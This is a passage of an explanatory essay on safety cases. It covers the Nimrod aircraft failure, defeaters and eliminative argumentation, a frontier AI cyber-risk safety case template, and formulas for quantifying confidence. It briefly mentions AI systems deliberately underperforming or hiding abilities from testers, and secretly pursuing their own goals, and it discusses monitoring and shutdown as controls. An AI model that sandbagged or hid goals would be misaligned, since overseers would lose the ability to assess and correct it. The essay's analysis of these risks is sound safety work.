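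Leveson's first reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is safe, and a regulator who reads only their argument may come to share their view. Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

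Leveson would prefer regulators to require a specific process, because a company following it does not choose which information to show them. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who approve civil aircraft don't also suffer badly from confirmation bias. The Nimrod case gives both some support. The rules required proper checks, but QinetiQ signed without doing them, so requiring a process does not guarantee that anyone follows it. Leveson could answer that an inspector can easily find out whether an adviser has read a report, whereas a biased argument may comply with every rule.

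Defenders of safety cases blame such failures on poor practice. Tim Kelly of the University of York warned in 2008, before the inquiry reported, that some companies wrote the safety case after they had finished the design. By then a redesign was usually too expensive, so they had to argue that each problem did not matter. Haddon-Cave endorsed Kelly's article. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more relevant, bring the work in-house and rename them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them. They regard "paper safety" as the result of doing safety cases badly, and warn that AI developers could repeat the mistake.

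Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers always wait until the end of development to write safety cases, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. This seems right, because the Nimrod inquiry supports both explanations. Budget cuts and constant reorganisation at the MOD had distracted people from safety, which would have weakened any method. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway is the bias Leveson describes. If ordinary organisations under ordinary pressure usually write biased safety cases, blaming poor practice does little to defend the method.

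### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nobody has good evidence about how much safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence for any of the benefits of safety cases, although they point out that people could question other safety activities in the same way. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases, but did not measure the effect on accidents. They suggested that hospitals might use safety cases to describe risks openly rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

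Such an effect would be hard to measure. If an industry averages one major accident every 20 years and safety cases halve that rate, the chance of 20 years without an accident rises only from 37% to 61%, so an accident-free period would be weak evidence that safety cases work. Industries also tend to change many things at once after a disaster, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them.

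Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved XV230. This is plausible, because much of the necessary information was available to anyone who looked at the aircraft or its maintenance records. But he knew which hazard had caused the accident, while the people preparing the safety case had to find it among many others.

### Searching for defeaters

Without better evidence, the sensible course is to change the parts of the method that make bias more likely. Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a better process would help more than new diagrams or software, and that the process should include a search for ways the system may be unsafe.

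A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or a step in an argument might fail. The Nimrod's authors wrote that insulation kept the surface of the hot pipe cooler than the air inside it. An auditor could question this in three ways:

- The claim might be false, because parts of the pipe might have no insulation.
- The evidence might be unreliable, because the drawings might not match a 35-year-old aircraft.
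- The conclusion might not follow, because a surface can be cooler than the air inside and still be hot enough to ignite fuel.

The last doubt would remain even if the insulation were perfect. People who check only whether each statement is true will often miss doubts like this.

Eliminative argumentation is a method of building a whole safety case from such doubts. Analysts list the reasons why a claim might be false, investigate each one, and become more confident as they rule them out. Evidence counts only if it removes a doubt. A hundred more uneventful flights without mid-air refuelling, for example, would not reduce the doubt about whether refuelling can start a fire.

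The table applies the method to H73, where the claim is that the risk of a fire around the hot pipe is tolerable. The second and third columns come from the Military Aviation Authority's account of the safety case.

| Reason for doubt | According to the safety case | What a check would have found |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe may be hot during flight | Crews used it only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout flights, for air conditioning |
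| Its surface may ignite fuel | Insulation kept it cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| Fuel may leak inside the compartment | A coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about once a fortnight |
| Fuel may get in from outside | The authors had not considered this | Fuel had overflowed during earlier refuelling and could re-enter the fuselage |
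| Nobody may be able to stop a fire | The compartment had equipment to detect and suppress fires | It had neither |

All five doubts remain, so this evidence did not justify classifying H73 as tolerable. A fire needs both fuel and heat, so keeping hot air out of the pipe during flight would have removed most of the danger, even while the leaks continued.

The safety case described four protections against this fire. All four descriptions were wrong because the authors had not checked their documents against the real aircraft or asked the people who flew and repaired it. An auditor who found one error should therefore have doubted the other descriptions too.

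An auditor can report that the authors have ruled out three of five doubts about a claim, but that does not make the claim 60% probable. The remaining two may be the most serious, and the list may be incomplete. Authors who want a particular answer can also list doubts that are easy to dismiss. A reviewer should therefore write their own list of doubts before reading the authors' list, as with fault trees.

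### Challengers and the quality of evidence

Kelly observed that writing a safety case and criticising one require different skills, and that organisations often lack people who can criticise one. A good challenger needs time and access to the system, and should have no reason to fear the result. Pilots and maintenance crews should be among the challengers, because any Nimrod crew could have told BAE Systems when the hot pipe was in use.

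An organisation can test its reviewers by inserting, say, ten false statements into a copy of the safety case and counting how many each reviewer finds. A reviewer who approves the document without reading it will find none. If two reviewers each find seven but miss the same three, the second has added little protection, and the organisation should look for someone with different experience.

A safety case can also include a separate argument for trusting its evidence. The Military Aviation Authority now treats confidence in a safety case as a topic of its own. For the leak rate, the separate argument would state who counted the leaks, on which aircraft and over what period. A chapter of the inquiry's report, available from the veterans' group UKMAMS OBA, criticises the lack of any monitoring of leak trends, so this argument would have been hard to write.

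Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem too. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If leaks happened once in a million flying hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year, which would take almost 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. The rate may have been for a single coupling. Even then, if each aircraft had 100 couplings, about 30 Nimrods would have had to fly nonstop all year.

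## An AI safety case for cyber risk and the attempt to put a number on it

Simple arithmetic exposed the Nimrod's leak rate, but most claims in a safety case have no number. This was also true of an early template for AI safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) described how a developer could argue that releasing a new model would not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute.

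The template sets out an inability argument, which claims that the system lacks the ability to do the harm, even without safeguards. If a system has that ability, its developer needs to argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the system will behave well anyway (a trustworthiness argument). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood of the three and developers already relied on it.

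### The template's two branches

The main claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into a claim about conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and a claim about novel attacks, which do not. Together, the two claims cover every attack.

For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the system would not make attackers more capable. The argument has three stages:

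1. The developer lists scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. A system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. The developer chooses exercises to stand in for each scenario and sets a pass mark, ideally by measuring how people with different levels of skill perform.
3. The developer tests the system and shows that its score stays below the mark.

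The evidence includes expert opinion, experiments with people, test results and independent reviews. The developer must also show that testers tried hard enough to bring out the system's full ability and that the system did not deliberately underperform.

Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks the template relies on what the company will do after release. Its evidence is a plan for monitoring attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The template claims that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, but this evidence supports a weaker claim, because monitoring can only detect an attack that has already begun.

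The template suits the models of 2024 better than the strongest models of 2026. The developer of a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos could not truthfully claim that the model can't help attackers, and would need a control or trustworthiness argument instead. The inability argument may still work for much weaker models, and developers of stronger ones can reuse the scenarios and exercises to test a system with its safeguards switched on. The branch about novel attacks does not depend on inability, but its emergency procedure requires the company to be able to switch the system off, which is impossible if anyone can download the model.

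### Why a yes-or-no claim needs a confidence

Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that their template treats every supported claim as 100% true, and suggested that someone try adding probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did so a few months later in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

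The paper compares a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, someone planning a wedding needs to know that as well as the forecast. Likewise, an executive who reads that a system's risk is acceptable needs to know how likely the argument is to be right. The developer can often raise confidence in the argument by claiming less. For example, "the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is below 1%" is easier to support than "the system poses no cyber risk".

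A confidence figure could also help developers see which doubts matter most and when further checking stops being worth the effort. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of risk requires, but AI developers have no such standard. Many safety specialists doubt that numbers can substitute for one. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

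### Fifty copies of a language model as a panel

Most claims in the template need an expert's judgement. The Delphi method is one way to collect such judgements. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least between rounds counted for more in the final figure.

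The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They found that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had months of extra information. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The panel avoided extreme probabilities, which may partly explain its good calibration.

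The panel then judged the template's eight defeaters, the specific reasons why its claims might fail.

| Reason for doubt | Panel's probability that it is justified |
|---|---|
| Harm from novel attacks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay secret, so the list of scenarios may omit them | 69% |
| Testers under pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly | 66% |
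| Combined test scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| Testers may not know how others have improved similar models | 62% |
| Attackers may have better training data than the testers | 73% |
| The system may hide its abilities even from testers who retrain it | 19% |

If these figures are right, there is at most a 27% chance that none of the eight doubts is justified, however the doubts depend on one another. If the doubts are independent, the chance is about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts, so the figures describe an unfinished template rather than a safety case that a company would submit.

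There are also reasons to distrust the panel. When the researchers ran it ten times, its answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. The method is repeatable, then, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake, whatever roles they play. Unlike the Metaculus questions, most of these defeaters have no definite answer by a set date. One defeater, for example, is that harm *may* outpace monitoring. That is almost certainly true, but a developer needs to know how often it would happen. Barrett and colleagues thought a mixture of human experts and language models would work better.

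### Passing confidence up the argument

To show how the doubts combine, Barrett and colleagues expanded part of the branch about novel attacks. They imagined a company claiming that it could detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days, which requires three steps. For each step, they assumed one probability that the claim is true given the evidence and another that a supporting assumption holds, such as that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real emergency. They multiplied the two.

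| Step | Probability given the evidence | Supporting assumption | Confidence in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The company revises its safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| It takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The product rule gives a probability of 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%, that all three steps succeed. The doubts about the steps are 52%, 19% and 44%. Their total is 115%, which is more than 100%, so the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of zero. A seventh number, 80%, covers the assumption that each step starts as soon as the last one ends. Including it reduces the product to 17%.

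The researchers then asked how good all seven numbers would have to be for the company to be 95% confident in its seven-day claim. If all seven are equal, the product rule requires:

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

The sum of doubts divides the permitted 5% of doubt equally among the seven components, so each needs 99.29% confidence, almost the same figure. With 70 necessary components, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such figures for claims about new technology and future behaviour, and noted that even 95% overall might be too low where the possible harm is severe.

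### Whether the case, the panel or the structure is at fault

Neither result comes from the panel, which judged only the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues chose the probabilities in the chain for illustration, and the 99.3% depends only on the number of components and the 95% target. MIRI's near-certainty about extinction similarly requires a very high probability for each of its claims.

Barrett and colleagues worried that the product rule behind the 22% was inaccurate because the same team, budget and research might affect all three steps. Bloomfield and Rushby later found that the rule is exact for this chain. The company revises its safety case after detecting an attack, and shuts the system down after finding that the safety case no longer holds. Each step's confidence therefore already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, as the chain rule requires.

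The result still depends on the accuracy of its inputs. An assessor might estimate a 56% chance of shutdown by thinking of an average company, but a company that has completed the first two steps on time is probably better organised than average. If its chance of completing the shutdown on time is 80%, the overall probability rises from 22% to 31%.

The company can also miss one of the three deadlines and still finish within seven days, for example if monitoring takes three days but the revision takes only two. The 22% is therefore a lower limit. If the company has a 40% chance of finishing within seven days when at least one step misses its deadline, the overall probability is 22% plus 40% of the remaining 78%, or about 53%.

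A 78% chance of missing a deadline also doesn't mean a 78% chance of harm. If the chance of a novel attack in a given year is 5%, the chance of an attack followed by a slow response is about 4%. That differs from the figure in the audit, though it might still be too high.

One claim in the example is weak: that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day. Even if there are only ten attacks and monitoring has a 95% chance of detecting each one in time, the chance of detecting all ten is about 60% if the detections are independent. Barrett and colleagues thought the doubt about monitoring was probably justified, since attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. No formula can fix this, so the company would have to improve its monitoring or claim less.

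The argument's structure lowers confidence further, because every step is necessary and none has a backup. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining different sources of information about attacks. If two independent sources each gave 48% confidence, the chance that at least one would work would be 73%, which would raise confidence in the whole argument from 22% to 33%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 45%, so the company would also need a more reliable way to shut the system down, perhaps by having an outside authority oversee the decision.

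The template relies on monitoring for novel attacks because nobody can foresee them. But before accepting any remaining doubt about the monitoring, assessors have to judge how likely a missed attack is and how much damage it would do, which means estimating the risk from these same unforeseeable attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into limiting the damage from unexpected attacks.

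Barrett and colleagues also warn against reading too much into their numbers. They examined only a small fragment with one kind of structure, and other structures might do better. A thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one simply because it spells out more claims. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure to compensate, but this adds another subjective judgement. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe.

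A developer who wants a probability of harm could make it part of the safety case's claim and argue for it directly. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* estimates the expected yearly impact in nine cyber risk scenarios by multiplying three terms, including the frequency of attacks and their probability of success. This estimate is more useful to decision-makers, but they still need to know how far to trust it. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits on risk because they thought nobody could yet check them reliably.

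### Which doubts to investigate first

In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the main one, even if the calculated confidence is high. The team can resolve the defeater by refuting it or by accepting it as a small remaining doubt.

Barrett and colleagues therefore propose an order for investigating defeaters. The team begins with those that challenge the logic of the argument, and then turns to those that might force large changes to the system or the safety case. Leaving these until later could waste work, because a major change may make earlier checks irrelevant. The team ranks the rest with a formula, shown here with equal weights:

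score = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort

Their example compares two doubts about the seven-day claim, again with assumed numbers. The first is that novel attacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Its probability is 0.75, refuting it would raise confidence in the seven-day claim by 0.08, and the effort is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is therefore (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. The second doubt is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. The corresponding figures are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, for a score of 0.85. The first doubt scores higher, so the team should investigate it first.

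The order is reasonable here, but adding the first two numbers can give strange results. A doubt with a probability of 0.9, no effect on the main claim and an effort of 0.3 would score 3 and go to the top of the list. Multiplying the first two numbers would give it a score of zero. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the choice of weights strongly affects the ranking, and advise teams to try several sets. They also assume that the doubts are independent, although a single test may settle two at once.

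### What AI developers borrowed from other industries

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism in a conference paper published in July 2026. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of use. AI developers, they argue, mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a system they have already built. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because test planes didn't crash. If AI developers start a safety case only after building the system, the method's record in other industries is no longer a good reason to expect it to work for AI.

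Feakins and colleagues also directly criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with a list of evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They are right, and the seven-day example shows why spelling out the argument matters. Once Barrett and colleagues had written out the steps and their deadlines, a reader could see that the argument assumed no delay between steps.

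The complaint about timing is only partly fair, because the template requires monitoring and revision after release. But the template doesn't cover decisions during development, such as changing the training to limit dangerous abilities. Evidence of such decisions would give the developer a reason besides test results to expect the system to be harmless. This reason would be weaker for AI than for an aircraft engine. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what an AI system can do only after training it, and that its risks can change with further training, new tools or a new setting. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests than those for engines do, and developers will have to repeat the tests when the system changes.

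### Testing whether decision-makers understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that a good safety case is becoming weaker evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Teams work under growing time pressure, and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody has properly understood.

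They propose that the person who decides on a release should state personally, with evidence, that they understand four things well enough: the decision, why they framed it that way, the system in its setting, and the argument for its safety. The decision-maker should be able to explain each one, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. In the seven-day example, an examiner might ask an executive what happens to the company's claim if monitoring takes three days.

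A separate document examines the reasoning itself, including whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. For example, treating very reliable safeguards as independent may be true enough when all of them must work, but not when each is meant to work if the others fail.

The researchers tried the method on two cases. In the first, a fictional robot company was deciding whether to let an AI system write code for robots that work alongside people, and the danger was that the AI might secretly pursue its own goals. The second was the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to apply the method to both, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument.

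This is weak evidence that the method would improve real decisions. The researchers tried out their own proposal and have not yet asked any decision-makers the questions they wrote for them. A stronger test would give executives several safety cases, some with serious faults, and check whether those who do well on the questions are better at rejecting the faulty cases.

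## Formulas for confidence in a safety argument, tested and revised

Barrett and colleagues used two formulas, the product rule and the sum of doubts, to combine their confidence in the steps of the seven-day response. Engineers have proposed many others since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve published methods for NASA. A journal published a shorter version in 2017.

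For each method, they tried to reproduce its inventors' published example. They then altered the example and looked for results that no safety engineer would accept. They kept the inventors' weights and settings wherever they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the method. They found such results for nine of the twelve methods. The published examples for the other three were too incomplete or unclear to alter.

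The inventors had little evidence that their methods work well in most cases, though a method that gives an absurd answer in one case still might. Only two teams had gone beyond worked examples and appeals to theory. One asked 31 students to judge small arguments. Its formula differed from the students' judgements by about as much as a student's two judgements of the same argument differed from each other. This is encouraging, but the team had tuned the formula on the same judgements. The other team showed its method to 21 safety experts, and 13 of them thought it would make assessments more accurate.

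### Two implausible results

Several of the methods average the confidence in the subclaims, so splitting a subclaim can raise the result even when nobody has learned anything new about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an argument with two subclaims, one at 95% and one at 50%, which average 72.5%. If an engineer divides the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones and gives each 95%, the average of all eleven is 90.9%, although the weak subclaim is as doubtful as before.

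A long list of hazards can hide a weak subclaim in the same way. Graydon and Holloway applied one averaging method to a system with 21 hazards and assumed that the evidence about one of them was worthless. The score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, although one uncontrolled hazard was enough to destroy the Nimrod.

Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe. One of its inputs was 85% confidence that the engineers had listed every significant hazard. When Graydon and Holloway cut this input to 0.1%, the answer fell only to 86.4%, and when they raised it to 99.9%, the answer rose only to 90.0%. Someone who is almost sure that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. All three results fit a simple formula:

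confidence in safety = 90% × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list)

Even completely distrusting the list could therefore lower the answer by only 3.6 percentage points. The inventors had described one of the probability tables in their example as "very arbitrary".

### Why the older rules fell out of favour

Multiplying confidence in subclaims does not hide weak ones, but it can make a strong argument look very weak. Graydon and Holloway applied one such method to a system with 20 hazards. They assumed complete confidence that four hazards were under control, very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method gave very low confidence in the system's safety. It gave the same rating when they assumed complete confidence about 19 hazards and almost no evidence about the twentieth.

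The low answer is more reasonable than it seems. "Very high confidence" was four out of five on the method's scale. If that means a probability of 80%, and the hazards are independent, the chance that all 13 are under control is about 5%. But because the method gives both systems the same verdict, engineers can't use it to tell whether they have many small doubts or one serious gap.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidence in the subclaims when these are independent, or adding up the doubts as a cautious alternative. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either rule for general use because they had found that both almost always give very low confidence in the main claim and take little account of the argument's structure.

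Suppose a safety case rests on 20 independent pieces of evidence, each with a 95% chance of being right. If all 20 are necessary, the product rule correctly gives 36%. But suppose the same 20 pieces support ten necessary claims, with two pieces for each claim, either of which is enough to establish it. Each claim is then 99.75% probable, and all ten together are 97.5% probable. The product rule would still give 36%, and the sum of doubts would give zero in both cases.

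Bloomfield and Rushby still use the old rules as warning signs, because the results drop sharply when a subclaim is weak.

### A formula for each type of argument

Their new method starts from why an argument has several subclaims. They call any scenario in which a claim would be false a "concern", and confidence in the claim rises as the evidence eliminates concerns. The right formula depends on whether the subclaims eliminate the same concerns or different ones. The table applies each formula to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

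| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts (old rule) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product rule (old rule) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Steps that build on each other | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate cases of equal weight | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Separate cases with weights of 50%, 20% and 30% | (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.85) + (0.3 × 0.8) | 0.86 |
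| Overlapping support | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse, independent evidence | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The chain rule applies when steps build on each other, as in the response to a novel cyberattack, so 0.89 and 0.95 are conditional probabilities.

A weighted average is for cases that exclude one another and together cover everything. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence is 90%, 95% and 80% in the three cases, the average is:

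(0.6 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.80) = 90.5%

Support overlaps when one piece of evidence eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated, as when a short test repeats part of a longer one. The weaker evidence then adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but they recommend the formula as a cautious estimate when nobody can show that two pieces of evidence are independent.

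The last formula multiplies the doubts, as in the earlier example of software tested for unreachable code. It applies when different kinds of evidence support the same claim and are unlikely to all be wrong at once.

The same three numbers can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so choosing the wrong formula can cause a much larger error than a small mistake in the inputs. If the conclusion needs all three subclaims to be true, it cannot be more probable than the least probable subclaim, which is 80%. The four highest results in the table are all above 80%, so they can be right only if the conclusion can hold when one of the subclaims is false.

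This matters most for the weighted average. The 90.5% is reasonable for the claim that the system will cope with the next emergency, which will belong to one of the three cases. But all three may arise during the system's working life, and the probability that it can cope with all of them is at most 80%, or only 68% if the three are independent. A developer who reports the average as confidence that the system is safe is reporting only the confidence that it will cope with the next emergency.

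Fixed weights solve the splitting problem. If the ten small subclaims share the 50% weight of the one they replaced, the result stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead answer that each small subclaim should deserve less confidence than the original. But with equal weights, confidence in each would have to fall from 95% to about 75% to keep the average unchanged, and nothing guarantees that it would.

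### How much depends on independence

Multiplying doubts is valid only if the evidence is independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two subclaims that each give 49% confidence in the same conclusion. The formula gives 74% for the pair, but the true figure could be as low as 49%, if both subclaims eliminate the same concerns, or as high as 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

They say that this kind of error can be larger when confidence is low. That is true of the confidence figure, but the formula can understate the doubt by a much larger factor when confidence is high, as with the reliable backup systems in a reactor. For two subclaims at 49% confidence, the formula gives a doubt of 26%, and the real doubt can be at most about twice that. For two subclaims at 99%, the formula gives 0.01%, and the real doubt can be a hundred times that.

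Developers therefore have to state the assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby call a claim about the conditions under which a step in the argument works a "sideclaim". Here the sideclaim is that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in this sideclaim, so the final figure cannot exceed that confidence. In the example of unreachable code, testing and automatic analysis together gave 99.5%. If the assessor is 90% confident that they are diverse enough, the result is 99.5% × 90%, or just under 90%.

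The cap stops a developer from claiming 99.5% on the strength of an assumption that nobody has examined, but in this example it is too severe. Testing alone gave 95%, so adding the analysis has apparently lowered confidence by five points. If the two methods turn out to share a weakness, the developer still has the test results. A better estimate counts both possibilities:

(90% × 99.5%) + (10% × 95%) = 99%

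### A Bayesian network for software tests

Some subclaims depend on one another in ways that none of these formulas can represent. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain fact to the ones it influences. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that influence it. Software can use these tables to work out how learning one fact should change the probabilities of the others.

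In their example, engineers use the same specification to write a program and to build a test oracle, the standard for judging whether the program's output in each test is right. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause errors in both. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle about 98%. If it is wrong, these chances fall to 50% and about 1%. The next table gives the probability that the program passes its tests.

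| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 100% | 50% |
| Program wrong | 5% | 30% |

Only 1% of specifications are wrong, but they account for about a third of the wrong programs. These programs pass nearly 30% of the time, because the oracle is almost always wrong too. Overall, a wrong program passes 13.7% of the time. If errors in the oracle had nothing to do with errors in the program, it would pass only 5.9% of the time. (Bloomfield and Rushby print 33% instead of 13.7%, but that does not follow from their tables.)

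Engineers can also use the network to find an improvement. Checking an oracle directly is difficult, but they can check whether a specification is easy to test. In the example, 95% of correct specifications are easy to test, but only 20% of wrong ones are. If the company rejects specifications that are hard to test, a wrong program passes 7.6% of the time, and the doubt about a program that has passed falls from 0.21% to 0.09%.

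Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked" these probabilities "from the air". They think the main benefit of a network is that it makes people consider how the subclaims affect one another. In this case, the network drew attention to the oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct.

Building a network takes human insight. The diagram of a safety argument does not show that the program and the oracle share a specification, so software that converts the diagram will leave out that link. Building a network also takes a lot of work. Graydon and Holloway describe one method that needs twelve facts and nine probabilities for every step of reasoning, and a full safety case may have thousands of steps. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use networks only for the parts of an argument with complicated dependencies.

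### When more good evidence lowers confidence

Developers often add a second line of evidence to make a safety argument more convincing. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to test the effect of this in an idealised example. They found that a second line can add little confidence, and that a favourable result from it can even lower confidence.

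An invented example shows how this can happen. A program has an 80% chance of being safe, and two tools check it for dangerous faults. When working properly, each tool reports no problems for half of safe programs and 5% of dangerous ones. Both tools read their settings from the same file, which has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If it is corrupt, both tools report no problems for every program.

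| Evidence | Probability that the program is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One clean report | 93.8% |
| Two clean reports, from tools with separate settings files | 98.3% |
| Two clean reports, from tools that share a settings file | 92.7% |

Either clean report alone would be evidence that the program is safe, but when the tools share a file, the second report makes the program look slightly less safe. If a dangerous program has passed the first tool, there is a 69% chance that the file is corrupt, in which case the program is certain to pass the second tool too. If a safe program has passed, the file is more likely to be intact, so the second tool still has a substantial chance of reporting a problem. A second clean report is therefore more likely for a dangerous program (71%) than for a safe one (59%). It also raises the probability that the file is corrupt from 21% to 36%.

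More clean reports from tools that share the settings file would lower confidence further, back towards the original 80%. None of Bloomfield and Rushby's simple formulas for combining evidence would predict this drop. Multiplying the doubts would raise confidence with every report, and taking the largest figure would leave it at 93.8%. Checking the settings file would help the developer more than buying a third tool.

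### Judging soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not threaten their method, because they calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed other checks. They had already treated logical soundness and probability as separate questions in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Assessors must first resolve the defeaters and decide that the subclaims are true and that the conclusion follows from them. Assessors would reject a subclaim with only 50% confidence, so they would not calculate the misleading 90.9%.

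The example of the incomplete hazard list does not need this defence, because the calculation accounts for the problem without any earlier judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in it. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence that the list is complete is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

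Averaging, by contrast, does not expose a weak subclaim, so the only protection is an assessor who refuses to accept that subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much confidence a subclaim needs to count as true, and their examples do not suggest a consistent threshold. They illustrate independence with two subclaims at 49% confidence, and they recalculate Barrett and colleagues' chain without objecting to a step with only 48%.

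Suppose a system has 20 equally important hazards, and confidence is 99% for 19 of them and 75% for the last. If the assessor accepts the 75% subclaim as true, the average is 97.8%. If the assessor rejects it, the argument fails and no average is calculated. The assessor's unquantified decision about one subclaim therefore matters much more than the calculation. The product rule would at least have produced a figure low enough to serve as a warning, since the chance that all 20 hazards are under control is 62% if they are independent.

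Judging soundness first still makes sense because Graydon and Holloway worried that a high overall figure would give engineers an excuse not to investigate a failed test. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, engineers have to deal with the failed test before they can calculate anything. They then use numbers for more limited purposes, such as to help decide how much checking a less critical part needs.

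But a figure calculated this way assumes that the argument is sound, so it cannot also be evidence that the argument is sound. Three organisations approved the Nimrod's safety case, and anyone who calculated confidence from their approval would have repeated their mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest allowing separately for the chance that the argument is wrong, as Ord and colleagues do. That chance depends mainly on how reliably assessors recognise unsound arguments.

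Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method of calculating confidence. Different people should reach similar answers about the same argument, the answer should not change much when engineers divide the argument differently, and systems whose safety arguments receive low confidence should have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with worked examples but have not reported putting it through tests like these. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that little is known about how people use such methods in practice.

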